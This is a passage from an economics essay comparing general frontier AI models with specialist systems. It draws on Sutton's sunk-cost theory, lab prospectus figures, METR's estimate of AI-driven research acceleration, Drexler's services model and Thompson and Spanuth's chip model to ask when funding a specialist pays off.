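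Products spread in a similar way. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, in February 2025. In January 2026 it released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files and operates other programs. According to the prospectus, Cowork was adopted faster than Claude Code had been at the same stage. Anthropic could use what it had learned from building an agent for programmers to sell agents to other workers, such as accountants.

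Coding skill also helps a lab build its next model. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), so the same improvement can both attract programmers as customers and cut research costs. Korinek and Vipra predicted this "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal model develops the next one fastest. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this loop the core of Anthropic's business plan.

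Specialist developers can buy coding help too, so the general side doesn't get all of this benefit. If AI programmers halve the cost of building a specialist, from 2 to 1, and everything else stays the same, the general model in the example has to cover 21 fields instead of seven to save money. Cheaper coding should lower the adaptation cost as well, but that cost has less room to fall because it started lower.

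Coding revenue also affects what the labs work on. A lab that earns a quarter of its revenue from programmers has a strong reason to make its next model better at programming, but little reason to make it better at a subject like soil chemistry. Soil chemists still benefit from models that reason better, work reliably for longer and write code to analyse soil data, but these benefits are by-products, and the economic incentives don't determine how large they are.

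### When answers are expensive

So far the calculation has ignored the cost of running the model. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo Ventures' findings, puts companies' spending on using AI at $176.8 billion a year and spending on model development at $102.5 billion. If serving customers takes 40 cents of each dollar they spend, about $106 billion is left, barely enough to pay for development. If it takes 60 cents, as it did at Anthropic in 2025, only $71 billion is left and investors have to cover the shortfall.

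Making one more copy of a traditional program costs almost nothing. General models have moved away from that pattern, because long reasoning adds to the cost of each answer and an agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one job. Agents now account for 80% of the tokens (the small units of text that models process and generate) on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and their use there has grown 37-fold since February 2026.

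Anthropic's accounts give a rough ceiling on this cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. The compute figure includes research, so serving customers took less than 48 cents per dollar of revenue. That is still far from zero, but much better than in late 2025, when the company's compute bill exceeded its revenue. Efficiency explains some of the improvement. According to the prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with the previous model.

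Running costs enter the test in the same way as adaptation costs, because each field adds its own. Suppose that over the model's life the general model costs 1 to run in each field and a specialist costs 0.2, because a specialist can be much smaller. The general model then costs 1.5 per field plus that field's share of F, and the specialist costs 2.2. The general model now becomes cheaper at 15 fields instead of seven. If running it costs 2 per field, specialists are cheaper for any number of fields.

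How much running costs matter depends on how many answers a field needs. A mathematician wants one proof and will pay a lot for it. A drug company scoring a billion candidate molecules would pay $10 million at one cent each and $1 billion at a dollar each. Vipra and Korinek made a similar point in 2023, when they wrote that a single answer was cheap but that businesses needed to know how many answers it took to replace a worker. High running costs are a smaller obstacle to reaching superhuman skill first than to making money, because a lab can afford one very expensive demonstration even in a field where customers will keep using the cheap specialist.

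### How much adaptation costs

Andrew Ng, who founded the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes adapting a model to particular tasks as slow manual work. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he writes that progress got harder once labs had trained on nearly all the open web. A lab that wants its model to do well in a niche of healthcare or finance may have to find or generate a lot of data for that niche, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng calls these "RL gyms", after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

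If Ng is right, much of F is really adaptation costs that the lab has paid for particular fields. If half of the original F of 10 went to data and training tasks for ten fields, the shared cost is 5 and the adaptation cost is 1 per field instead of 0.5. The total for those ten fields is still 15, but extending the model to more fields saves much less. With 100 fields, the general model costs 105 instead of 60. A field for which nobody has bought data or built tasks benefits only from the shared half.

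In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That would be about a quarter of what the company spent on research compute in 2025. Spread evenly over 100 fields, it would come to about $10 million each, which plenty of specialist start-ups can match. The spending is surely uneven, with most of it probably going to coding and computer use, where the customers are. The large part post-training has played in recent gains also fits Ng's account.

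Ng still expects rapid progress to continue through piecemeal improvements, helped by the models' ability to generalise to a limited degree. His account is an expert's description of laboratory practice and includes no measurements, so we can't use it to compare a with s, as the test requires.

An expensive dataset does not necessarily favour the specialist, either. If both kinds of developer have to gather the same data at a cost of 3, then a rises from 0.5 to 3.5 and s rises from 2 to 5. The difference is still 1.5, so the general model still becomes cheaper overall at seven fields. But using a general model that others have paid for now saves a field only 30% of a specialist's cost, compared with 75% in the original example. A better-informed or more determined specialist can easily overcome that smaller advantage.

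The answer also depends on who owns the data. Vipra and Korinek point out that a hospital adapting a general model usually already has the treatment records, so the extra cost is small. A lab that wanted to offer healthcare itself would have to acquire those records. Adaptation is therefore cheapest when the lab supplies the model and the customer supplies the data. But the hospital could also give its records to a specialist developer. If it gives them only to the specialist, the lab's adaptation cost may be prohibitive.

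### Data unlike anything in the general model

The saving from scope depends on the general model having already learned something that a specialist would have to learn from scratch. If it has learned nothing useful, adapting it amounts to training a specialist, so *a* is about as large as *s* and the last row of the table applies.

General models are trained mostly on text, code and images, but many sciences use other kinds of data. The 5-kilometre temperature grid of WeatherNext 3 has about 20 million cells, and a forecasting system has to learn how each cell affects its neighbours. Training data from the web includes a great deal of text about storms but presumably few such grids as raw numbers. Ng suspects that general models are weak even on images, and calls their method of converting pictures into tokens something of a hack.

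A better guide to what shared training saves in a field than the format of its data is whether the patterns that matter there appear often in what the model has already seen. Computer code looks unlike ordinary prose, but general models are excellent at it because the web contains so much of it. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, which a language model can process as easily as a sentence, but the rules that determine how the protein folds are nothing like English grammar.

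The company that owns a general model may help develop a specialist system even when the model itself contributes nothing. Of Korinek and Vipra's three inputs, only data is specific to a field. A lab can train a weather model and a language model on the same chips, and many of the same engineers can work on both. Google, for example, develops WeatherNext 3 with money and equipment from businesses that have little to do with weather. In such cases the economies of scope come from the company rather than the model, and the first superhuman system in the field may be a specialist built by a general AI company.

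## Judging what competition between the labs adds

The cost test treated F, the cost of training a general model, as given. In practice each lab decides how much to spend partly in response to its rivals, which can push F well above what an adequate model would cost. A larger F counts against the general model in the cost test, because customers have more to pay for, but it helps the model in a race to superhuman performance, even if the labs waste much of the money duplicating each other's work.

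### Sutton's theory

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some markets keep only a few large firms no matter how big the market grows. A sunk cost is money that a company can't recover if it leaves the market, such as the cost of a training run. Sutton called a sunk cost exogenous when technology sets it, like the cost of the smallest flour mill worth building, and endogenous when companies choose how much to spend to make their product more attractive.

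A simple example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose N labs with equally good models share a market in which customers spend S. Under one standard model of competition, each lab makes 1/N of the sales and keeps 1/N of its revenue after running costs, so it earns S ÷ N² before paying to develop its model. In a market of 160, four labs earn 10 each. If each model costs 10 to develop, the labs break even and no other lab enters. If the market grows to 640, four labs would earn 40 each, so new labs enter until there are eight, each earning 10 again.

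Suppose labs can spend more to make better models, and customers shift some of their spending to those models. Making a model 1% better adds 4.5% to its development cost. With four labs in a market of 160, getting 1% ahead earns a lab about 0.45 more and costs it 0.45, so no lab gains by doing it. In a market of 640, the same lead earns 1.8 and still costs 0.45, so every lab spends more and none gets ahead. They stop when each is spending 40, because another 1% would then cost the same 1.8 that it earns. If a fifth lab matched their spending, all five would earn 25.6 each, less than the 40 each had spent, so it stays out.

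| Market size | Labs if the cost is fixed at 10 | Labs if they compete on quality | Spending per lab if they compete on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 640 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| 1,440 | 12 | 4 | 90 |

The example's result of four labs depends on the 4.5% I chose for the cost of quality. Sutton claimed only that when companies compete through such spending, the leading firms' share of sales stays above some minimum greater than zero, however large the market grows. He compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries and found that large markets could support many small producers of goods like flour and canned vegetables, but not of heavily advertised goods like breakfast cereal.

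Competition makes budgets follow market size, and general models have the larger market. In the example, each lab spends a sixteenth of what its market is worth, so a specialist developer in a market of 16 would spend 1, while a frontier lab in a market of 640 would spend 40. Competition doesn't favour general models in itself, since drug companies also try to outspend each other.

The quality that labs compete on also has to matter to customers in many fields. Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) describes the makers of flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases. Different designs suit different uses, and research on one does little for the others. The industry spends heavily on research but still has room for many firms. If progress in AI came separately in each field, general labs would have no more reason to escalate than flowmeter makers do.

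### How well the theory fits frontier AI

Customers seem to respond to quality. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Seasonal demand may also have contributed.

Fixed spending also improves model quality, within limits. Korinek and Vipra point to scaling laws, which use past measurements to predict how much a model improves with more training compute. These predictions make a large training run a less risky investment, and labs increased the compute used to train frontier models about fourfold a year over 15 years. But some recent gains come from compute that the model uses while answering, which adds to the cost of every sale. Sutton's mechanism is weaker for these gains because a lab can't spread that cost over more customers.

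The market has become more concentrated while growing, and three labs now receive 69% of what companies spend on using AI. This fits the theory, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that training is getting more expensive for technical reasons. To tell the two apart, we need evidence that labs spend more because they are competing with each other. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place on LMSYS, a leaderboard on which users compare models' answers. This is evidence about the timing of releases, but little evidence about budgets. Anthropic's statements about automating research, discussed below, are more direct evidence.

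### Price cuts and imitation

Rivalry can also destroy the return on training. In what economists call Bertrand competition, sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of one more unit, leaving nothing to pay for development. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this in November 2024, when observers reported that the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. The top models were also close substitutes. Users preferred answers from the top-ranked model, OpenAI's, to those from the fourth-ranked, Anthropic's, only about 58% of the time. OpenAI's cost of generating a given amount of text had fallen 92% in under 20 months.

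xAI's fast entry is less of a problem for Sutton's theory than it seems, because xAI caught up by matching the leaders' spending. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in the top three. By then 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4, but that model was more than a year and a half old, and passing it was much easier than reaching the frontier.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the price war has not eliminated the leaders' returns. Compute cost the company 160% of its revenue in 2025 but only about 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). In that quarter it made its first operating profit, $974 million, or 8% of revenue. Under pure Bertrand competition, revenue could not have covered any of its research. A thin profit after research roughly matches Sutton's prediction, since labs in the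 example raise research spending until they only just break even.

The faster competitors catch up, the less time a lab has to earn back what it spent on a model. Suppose a model costs 10 to develop and earns 2 a month above running costs until an equally good free one appears. A nine-month lead brings in 18, but a three-month lead brings in only 6, and the lab loses money. If the market doubles, a three-month lead brings in 12, and the lab makes a profit again. Fast market growth can therefore keep labs competing even as followers catch up sooner.

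The free competitors are mostly open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Many of the strongest are Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This only roughly indicates how far open models trail, because some Chinese models are closed and Amodei gave no measurements. Companies that make their money elsewhere can also afford to give models away, as Meta did with Llama. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

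Labs that are behind can save a lot of work through distillation, which means sending the leading model many questions and training their own model to reproduce its answers. The leading lab can forbid this, block suspicious accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but it still has to show its customers the answers.

None of this does much to put specialist systems back in the lead. A hospital can adapt an open-weight general model to radiology for less than a frontier lab's model would cost. Imitation threatens the labs' ability to pay for their next models, and if it is severe enough, it slows progress in the best general models. But it also spreads existing general models into more fields.

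### The incentive to automate AI research

A lab gains from uses of its models that rivals can't imitate. The most valuable is probably its own research, because the lab can use a model internally without selling answers that rivals could copy. If OpenAI spends about $25 billion on research compute in 2026, a model that makes this research 20% more productive is worth roughly $5 billion a year to the company, about as much as the biology specialists have available to spend.

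The gain also carries over to every field the next general model serves. A better weather model improves forecasts but does little to help its developers train an even better one. No specialist market offers a comparable return, with the partial exception of chip design.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Research has not necessarily sped up by the same factor, since some of the extra code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In the next stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train new models themselves.

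Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop. This is the clearest sign of Sutton's mechanism in AI, because Anthropic presents the investment as something its rivals force on it. The prospectus may overstate the point, since it is both a sales document and a list of risks. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI is in the same race.

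In an early November filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation must plausibly be the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

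#### An estimate of the speed-up

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

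A few days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built on this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which put the speed-up due to AI alone at 1.7 times. Speed-ups multiply, so one way to get that figure is to take 80% of a doubling as 2 to the power 0.8, which is 1.74. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

They then estimated when a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. One method used their existing model of AI progress, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Half of those histories reach the milestone by February 2027. That date moves later if the histories must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. A simpler method extends the recent trend in AI models' research taste, meaning their skill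 at choosing what to try, and gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

Taking everything together, all the authors expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

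Such a large change rests heavily on one assessment of one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, fearing that its release "could accelerate other AI developers". METR measured Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's internal benchmark index, but other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. I trust the direction of the estimate more than the dates.

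Because of the restriction to well-specified tasks, faster AI research helps most in fields where a computer can score the result. It can't supply measurements that nobody has taken. Automated researchers could also build specialist systems in fields where a narrow design works best.

### Why the race might split or slow

Labs may try to escape the race by serving different customers. Korinek and Vipra noted that some developers already competed by making small models for laptops and phones. In the example, if only half the customers would switch labs, a 1% lead in a market of 640 is worth 0.9 instead of 1.8, and four labs would stop escalating at 20 each. A lab may also focus on particular fields, as several have begun to do in biology. That moves money from the shared core to the chosen field, which benefits at the expense of the others.

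Investors may also stop funding the labs. Anthropic's compute commitments of roughly $800 billion come to $80 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $67 billion a year, so the company needs further growth just to cover these bills. According to press commentary collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), Anthropic also relies on competitors for much of its computing power. Huxiu lists agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft.

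Commitments to pay for chips keep the race going for a while, because a lab saves little by leaving those chips idle. But if revenue fell short for long enough, the general labs would have to make cuts, while a publicly funded weather service might hardly be affected.

Labs can also slow down by choice. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). He called the delay very substantial for such a close race. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay is therefore some evidence that competition constrains labs less than they suggest.

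Its effect on capabilities is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, based on the AI Futures Project's model, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can use the time to improve its methods.

A waiting period before a lab uses a new model in its own research would do more, because it acts directly on the feedback. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These delays are short for a specialist developer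 that needs years to collect data.

Other labs have not matched the delay. OpenAI joined the call for a slower pace but did not commit to any concrete measures, according to AI Forecast Ledger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers who value them, but concedes that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real".

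### What to check

Whether competition between the labs still favours general models will depend on the market, and there are several public signs to watch, including how customers react to a new release. If revenue still moves to whichever lab has the slightly better model, a lead in quality is worth paying for. If customers stay with their current lab, or prices fall back to the cost of running the models, the labs can keep increasing their spending only if investors are willing to wait for returns.

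It helps to measure how far open-weight models lag on the field's own tasks, because a model that is nine months behind on a general leaderboard can be much further behind in radiology, or not behind at all. It also helps to find out how much of a lab's extra spending goes toward skills the field can use.

For automated research, the evidence to watch for is acceleration at developers other than Anthropic and on tasks outside software and mathematics. It also matters whether the labs still sell their strongest models. Specialist developers will share in the speed-up if they can rent the same models to do research, and will fall behind faster if the labs keep those models to themselves.

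## Deciding when a specialist system is worth funding

Competition between labs speeds up general models, so a specialist developer has less time to earn back its costs. But there is an old economic argument that growing markets favour specialists.

### Larger markets support narrower trades

In *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that people can specialise only as far as the market for their work allows. In the Scottish Highlands, every farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family because the nearest neighbours lived miles away. A nailer there could make 300,000 nails a year but would struggle to sell 1,000. The same nailer could make a living in a large town.

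*The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler, 1951) developed this into a theory of which tasks a firm does for itself. In a small industry, each firm does nearly everything, including tasks that would be cheaper on a larger scale. As the industry grows, one of those tasks becomes big enough to support a separate company, and the other firms start buying from it. For example, early cotton mills built their own machines, and independent machinery makers later took over the work. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, those makers diversified again, into paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators.

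On this argument, a growing AI market should support more specialist systems. But the argument also applies to frontier labs. Stigler noted that nineteenth-century England, then the world's largest economy, could develop "general" specialties further than other countries could. These included railways, shipping and banking, which served many industries. A frontier lab is this kind of supplier, and its specialty is general models.

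A larger market therefore helps both general and specialist systems, so market size alone can't settle which to fund. Pillai and Kim argue that the gains from a shared input, such as a semiconductor chip, depend partly on how similar the research needed to adapt it is across industries. Fields that need different research have more reason to pay for their own, as with Sutton's flowmeters.

Stigler's prediction also depends on competition. In *Market size and vertical integration*, Elberfeld (2002) confirmed the prediction in a formal model of markets with free entry, and treated restricted entry as a separate case. Training frontier models is closer to the restricted case.

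### The case for many bounded systems

Drexler (2019) predicted in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI would develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. People value AI for what it does, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. Developers already built broad systems by joining narrow ones. For example, a self-driving car that can hold a conversation has separate components for vision, planning and speech.

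Drexler also argued that optimising a system narrows it to its task. If a component has one job, any computing it spends on something else is waste, and a developer improving the component will remove it. As AI took over more of AI research, new services would become cheaper to develop. Together, the services could then do anything a single general system could do, partly because one of them would develop new services.

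The economist Robin Hanson has argued against a different prospect, that one system will improve itself so quickly that it outruns all the others. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) lists what this would take. The system must find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method, works across a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working over many orders of magnitude. In the version people fear, the system must also become an agent and its goals must change radically. Hanson puts the probability of all this at much less than 1%. In a podcast, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he adds that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly.

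Hanson relies heavily on past trends, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that it is unclear what rule of inference justifies extending them. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That is a bigger acceleration than most firms ever achieve, but it is far short of several orders of magnitude, and the leading labs are still within months of each other. Hanson's argument also supports specialists less than it seems to, because it is consistent with four general models advancing side by side, and all four could outperform a chemistry specialist.

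Goldfeder and colleagues make the most direct case for specialists. Besides the argument from finite resources, they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. A method does well on some problems because its assumptions suit them. This is weak support for specialists because the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern to learn. But the fields people pay for have a lot in common, such as arithmetic, cause and effect, and written explanation.

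Their example of AlphaFold is better evidence, because its developers designed both the model and its training for one scientific task and greatly improved on earlier methods. They also usefully distinguish knowing about a field from concentrating on it. They accept the "bitter lesson" that methods which use more compute tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. With more compute, a developer needs to know less about proteins, but they expect a system trained only on proteins to keep an advantage.

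They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at any human task, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. To get there, they recommend that systems first acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data. So even this argument for specialisation relies on a shared foundation, although they doubt that today's language models are the right one.

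### Specialised products from a few firms

Drexler's prediction has different implications for investment if specialist services share the same base models. Suppose a few companies train general models, and thousands of others adapt them to tasks such as reading scans or checking contracts, then shrink them to reduce running costs. Customers would see the many bounded services that Drexler described, but nearly all of those services would be built on a handful of base models. The market would therefore be concentrated among the companies that train those models rather than among the products customers use.

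Drexler has accepted much of this. His report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general language model. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he writes that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models are one general technology that provides many of them. He now thinks that generality makes specialisation easier. He had also argued that giving a single system broad abilities would add complexity, and he says language models undercut that argument "significantly (but not decisively)".

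A funder who wants a narrow product can therefore adapt a general model more cheaply than train a specialist. The specialist has to beat that adapted model, not just the off-the-shelf one.

If customers can adapt a general model themselves, that limits what a specialist developer can charge. Stigler observed that a new supplier can't charge more for a task than it costs customers to do it themselves. If 50 hospitals could each adapt a general model for $1 million a year and get equally good results, a specialist developer could collect at most $50 million a year from them. It could charge more only if its system gave better results, and the limit falls whenever general models become cheaper to adapt.

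### When buyers leave a general-purpose technology

General-purpose and specialised computer chips have competed in a similar way. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, modelled the choice between a general-purpose processor, which can run any program, and a specialised chip, which does a few kinds of calculation much faster. The specialised chip costs more because fewer buyers share its design cost. For the same money, a buyer could get a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last.

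Their model first works out how many years of general chips the price of one specialised chip would buy:

T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + D ÷ (v × Q))

Here m is how long a buyer keeps a general chip (about four years), D is the cost of designing the specialised chip (about $30 million), v is the cost of making one chip of either kind (about $50), and Q is the number of specialised chips. The factor of 2 appears because a general chip's price is split about equally between manufacturing and fixed costs.

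The specialised chip is the better buy if its speed-up exceeds the average performance of the general chips over those T years, relative to today's:

speed-up needed = (gᵀ − 1) ÷ (T × ln g)

The symbol g is the yearly growth factor of general chips, so 48% improvement a year makes it 1.48.

In an order of 167,000 specialised chips, the design cost adds $180 per chip, so each costs $230, compared with $100 for a general chip. The same money would buy 2.3 general chips, enough for 9.2 years. If general chips improve by 48% a year, they would average about ten times today's performance over that period, so the specialised chip has to be about ten times as fast as today's general chips from the start.

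General chips' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a buyer would need at each rate.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

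The last column is too favourable to specialised chips because, with an order of 27,000, the formula gives a T of 46 years, and nobody keeps a chip that long. Even so, slower general progress makes specialising worthwhile for much smaller markets.

Switching to a new chip also means paying programmers to rewrite software for it. At $11 a line, rewriting a 100,000-line program costs about $1 million. The same expense later discourages buyers from switching back.

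Thompson and Spanuth think each buyer who switches from general to specialised chips takes away revenue that would have paid for better general chips, so general chips improve more slowly and more buyers switch. Applications without a specialised chip of their own end up in a "slow lane". Something like this happened to household motors. Around 1917, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold an $11.50 universal motor that people could attach to various appliances, when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Motors didn't improve fast enough for one design to suit both a small fan and a blender, and manufacturers later built a different motor into each appliance.

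### Carrying the model over to AI

The variables translate fairly easily. The number of chips corresponds to the amount of use, the speed-up to the specialist's lead in quality, and the design cost to the cost of data and training. Rewriting software corresponds to connecting a new model to a customer's systems and checking that it is safe to rely on.

A funder needs to know how fast general models are improving in the field in question, because that rate may be far below the rate on the labs' favourite benchmarks. A new general model can be much better at programming and no better at interpreting seismic data, whereas a faster general chip speeds up almost every program.

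Low quality is also harder to make up for than low speed. A slow chip gives the same answers as a fast one, so a buyer can compensate by using more chips, but extra copies of a mediocre model only partly compensate for its errors. The value of being "four times better" also depends on the customer's threshold. Suppose a hospital will use a system without supervision once it makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases. Cutting errors from two per 1,000 to 0.5 is then worth a great deal because it crosses that threshold, while the same fourfold cut from eight to two is worth little.

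A specialist AI model's lead lasts longer than a specialized chip's because the developer can retrain the model and borrow methods from general research, while a chip can't change after it leaves the factory. But AI customers can also leave more easily. The buyer in Thompson and Spanuth's model pays at the start, so a large early advantage can make up for falling behind later. If a chip starts four times as fast as general chips that double in speed every year, the buyer benefits overall if they use it for less than about 3.4 years. At the same rates, a general AI model would catch up after two years, and a customer paying for the specialist model by the month could then switch.

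General and specialist systems can also complement each other. In 2018, general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone's main chip, and specialised circuits filled the rest. A general model can likewise pass work to a specialist, as the Gemini app does with WeatherNext 3, so the specialist gets more use as more people use the general model.

The fragmenting cycle has not started in AI, since the labs' revenue is growing quickly and their models are improving faster. If it does start, losing programmers would do the most damage, because they provide at least a quarter of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. If a specialist coding model took those customers, the general models that every other field relies on would improve more slowly.

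### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a specialist system costs $100 million and starts out four times as good as the best general model, by a measure that customers pay for. If the general model doubles in quality every year, it catches up in two years. To repay its cost in that time, the specialist has to earn $50 million a year, before discounting.

Now halve the general model's rate of improvement, so that it doubles every two years. The lead lasts four years, and the specialist needs only $25 million a year. (Halving the rate could also mean growth of 50% a year instead of 100%. In that case the lead lasts 3.4 years and the specialist needs $29 million a year.)

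Investors want a return as well as their money back. If they require 15% a year and the revenue arrives at the end of each year, the specialist system must earn $62 million a year for two years or $35 million a year for four.

The length of the specialist system's lead is the number of doublings the general model is behind, multiplied by the general model's doubling time. The next table gives this length and the yearly revenue needed, again before discounting.

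| Specialist's initial lead | General model doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months; the full $100 million in that time | 1 year; $100 million | 2 years; $50 million |
| 4 times | 1 year; $100 million | 2 years; $50 million | 4 years; $25 million |
| 16 times | 2 years; $50 million | 4 years; $25 million | 8 years; $12.5 million |

Increasing a specialist's lead from 4 times to 16 times only doubles the time before the general model catches up. That time also doubles if the general model improves at half the rate. A funder can often achieve the second more easily, by choosing a field where general models improve slowly.

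The table overstates the case for specialists in two ways. It measures the lead from when the specialist is finished, but the funder has to decide before the work begins. If the specialist takes a year to build and general models double in that time, a planned fourfold lead is only twofold at launch, and the developer has one year to earn $100 million. With doubling every two years, the same delay leaves three years, at $33 million a year. The table also assumes steady revenue until the general model catches up. If revenue instead falls in a straight line to zero as the lead shrinks, the original specialist, with its full two-year lead, has to start at $100 million a year.

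Retraining the specialist lengthens its lead. If the specialist doubles every two years while the general model doubles every year, the lead again lasts four years. If retraining costs $10 million a year, the specialist needs $35 million a year, still less than $50 million.

This calculation also affects which kind of system becomes superhuman first. Suppose the best human experts score 10 on some measure, general models score 3 and double every year, and a developer could build a specialist that scores 12 within a few months. If somebody funds it, the specialist is the first superhuman system in the field. If it couldn't earn back its cost during a lead of less than two years, nobody builds it, and a general model passes the experts about 21 months from now. General models can therefore come first in fields where a specialist would have been quicker, because investors expect general models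 to catch up. Mistaken expectations can also keep specialists from being funded. Investors who judge general progress by results in programming may turn down specialists in fields where general models are hardly improving.

### What protects a specialist

A specialist is safer if something slows general models down in its field, or lets its developer keep earning after they catch up.

Private measurements slow general AI labs down. A lab can't train on a drug company's failed experiments or a factory's record of faults unless the owner supplies them, and published research contains little of either. This protection is worth no more than the money and time a lab would need to obtain equivalent data. If a lab could repeat the measurements in six months for $20 million, the data protects the specialist for six months, or longer if the owner keeps adding to it faster than the lab can follow.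 The owner may also sell the data to a lab.

A good verifier, meaning a test, simulator or measurement that scores a model's output automatically, can favor either a specialist or a frontier lab. It lets a developer train a model by trial and error instead of by imitating people, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect systems that learn this way to surpass human performance. But if the verifier is public and runs on a computer, the developer with the most compute, usually a frontier lab, can make the most attempts. A verifier protects a specialist when it is private or is a slow physical test. If a laboratory can test 1,000 samples a week, its owner gets 52,000 results a year, and a rival can't match that by buying more chips.

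General models are expensive to adapt to data unlike text, which protects specialist systems that use such data from general competitors. A specialist company may still face competition from a frontier lab, which can train a narrow model too, as Google did with WeatherNext 3.

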